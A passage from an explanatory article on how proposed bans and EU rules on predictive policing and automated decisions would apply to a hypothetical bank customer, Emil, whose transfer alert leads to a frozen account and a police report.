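The police argument for crime maps is weaker because the evidence that they reduce crime is mixed. The British policing minister Kit Malthouse argued for letting courts test police algorithms, saying new legislation could "stifle innovation". Under that approach, whoever had to bring the case would bear the consequences of an early mistake.

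A police force could avoid a ban on predictions by calling its map a record. A map of last year's burglaries is not officially a prediction, but police using it would patrol much the same streets as with a predictive map, and maps of past crime also led to feedback loops in the Baltimore simulation. If the ban covered those maps too, officers could still rely on hunches, which nobody can audit.

It is unclear whether the ban would apply to Emil's bank. The 2022 letter addressed predictions that can "influence, inform, or result in" police action, as his alert did. But EU law requires banks to monitor transactions for money laundering, so legislators would have to exempt that monitoring or abolish the requirement.

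### Six answers for Emil

| Line | The alert | The frozen account | The police report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Not covered, because the bank acts on its own behalf | Not covered | Covered once police software profiles him |
| Effect on a person | Covered through what follows from it | Covered, unless an exception applies, and then with safeguards | Arguable, if staff report nearly every alert |
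| Linked data | Not covered, because the bank used its own records | Not covered | Possibly covered if the police combine it with other data |
| Search | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered while *Miller* stands |
| Measured dependence | Counts as person-level | No direct rule | No direct rule |
| Wider ban | Covered only if the ban includes banks | Same | Same |

Small changes to the facts alter the answers. If the bank switched to a model that uses only the transfer itself, the alert would pass the measured test, but software could still freeze Emil's account, so the effect line would still apply. If the police ran the monitor themselves to find suspects, the purpose line would make it high-risk, and Article 5(1)(d) might prohibit it. If an employee examined the account properly before freezing it, the effect line would probably no longer apply, even with the same model and data.

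That employee could also have asked Emil what the money was for, but none of the six lines requires the bank to ask before it freezes the account. If an exception in Article 22 lets the software decide, Emil can usually demand a human review and give his explanation afterwards, but the coach may have left by then.
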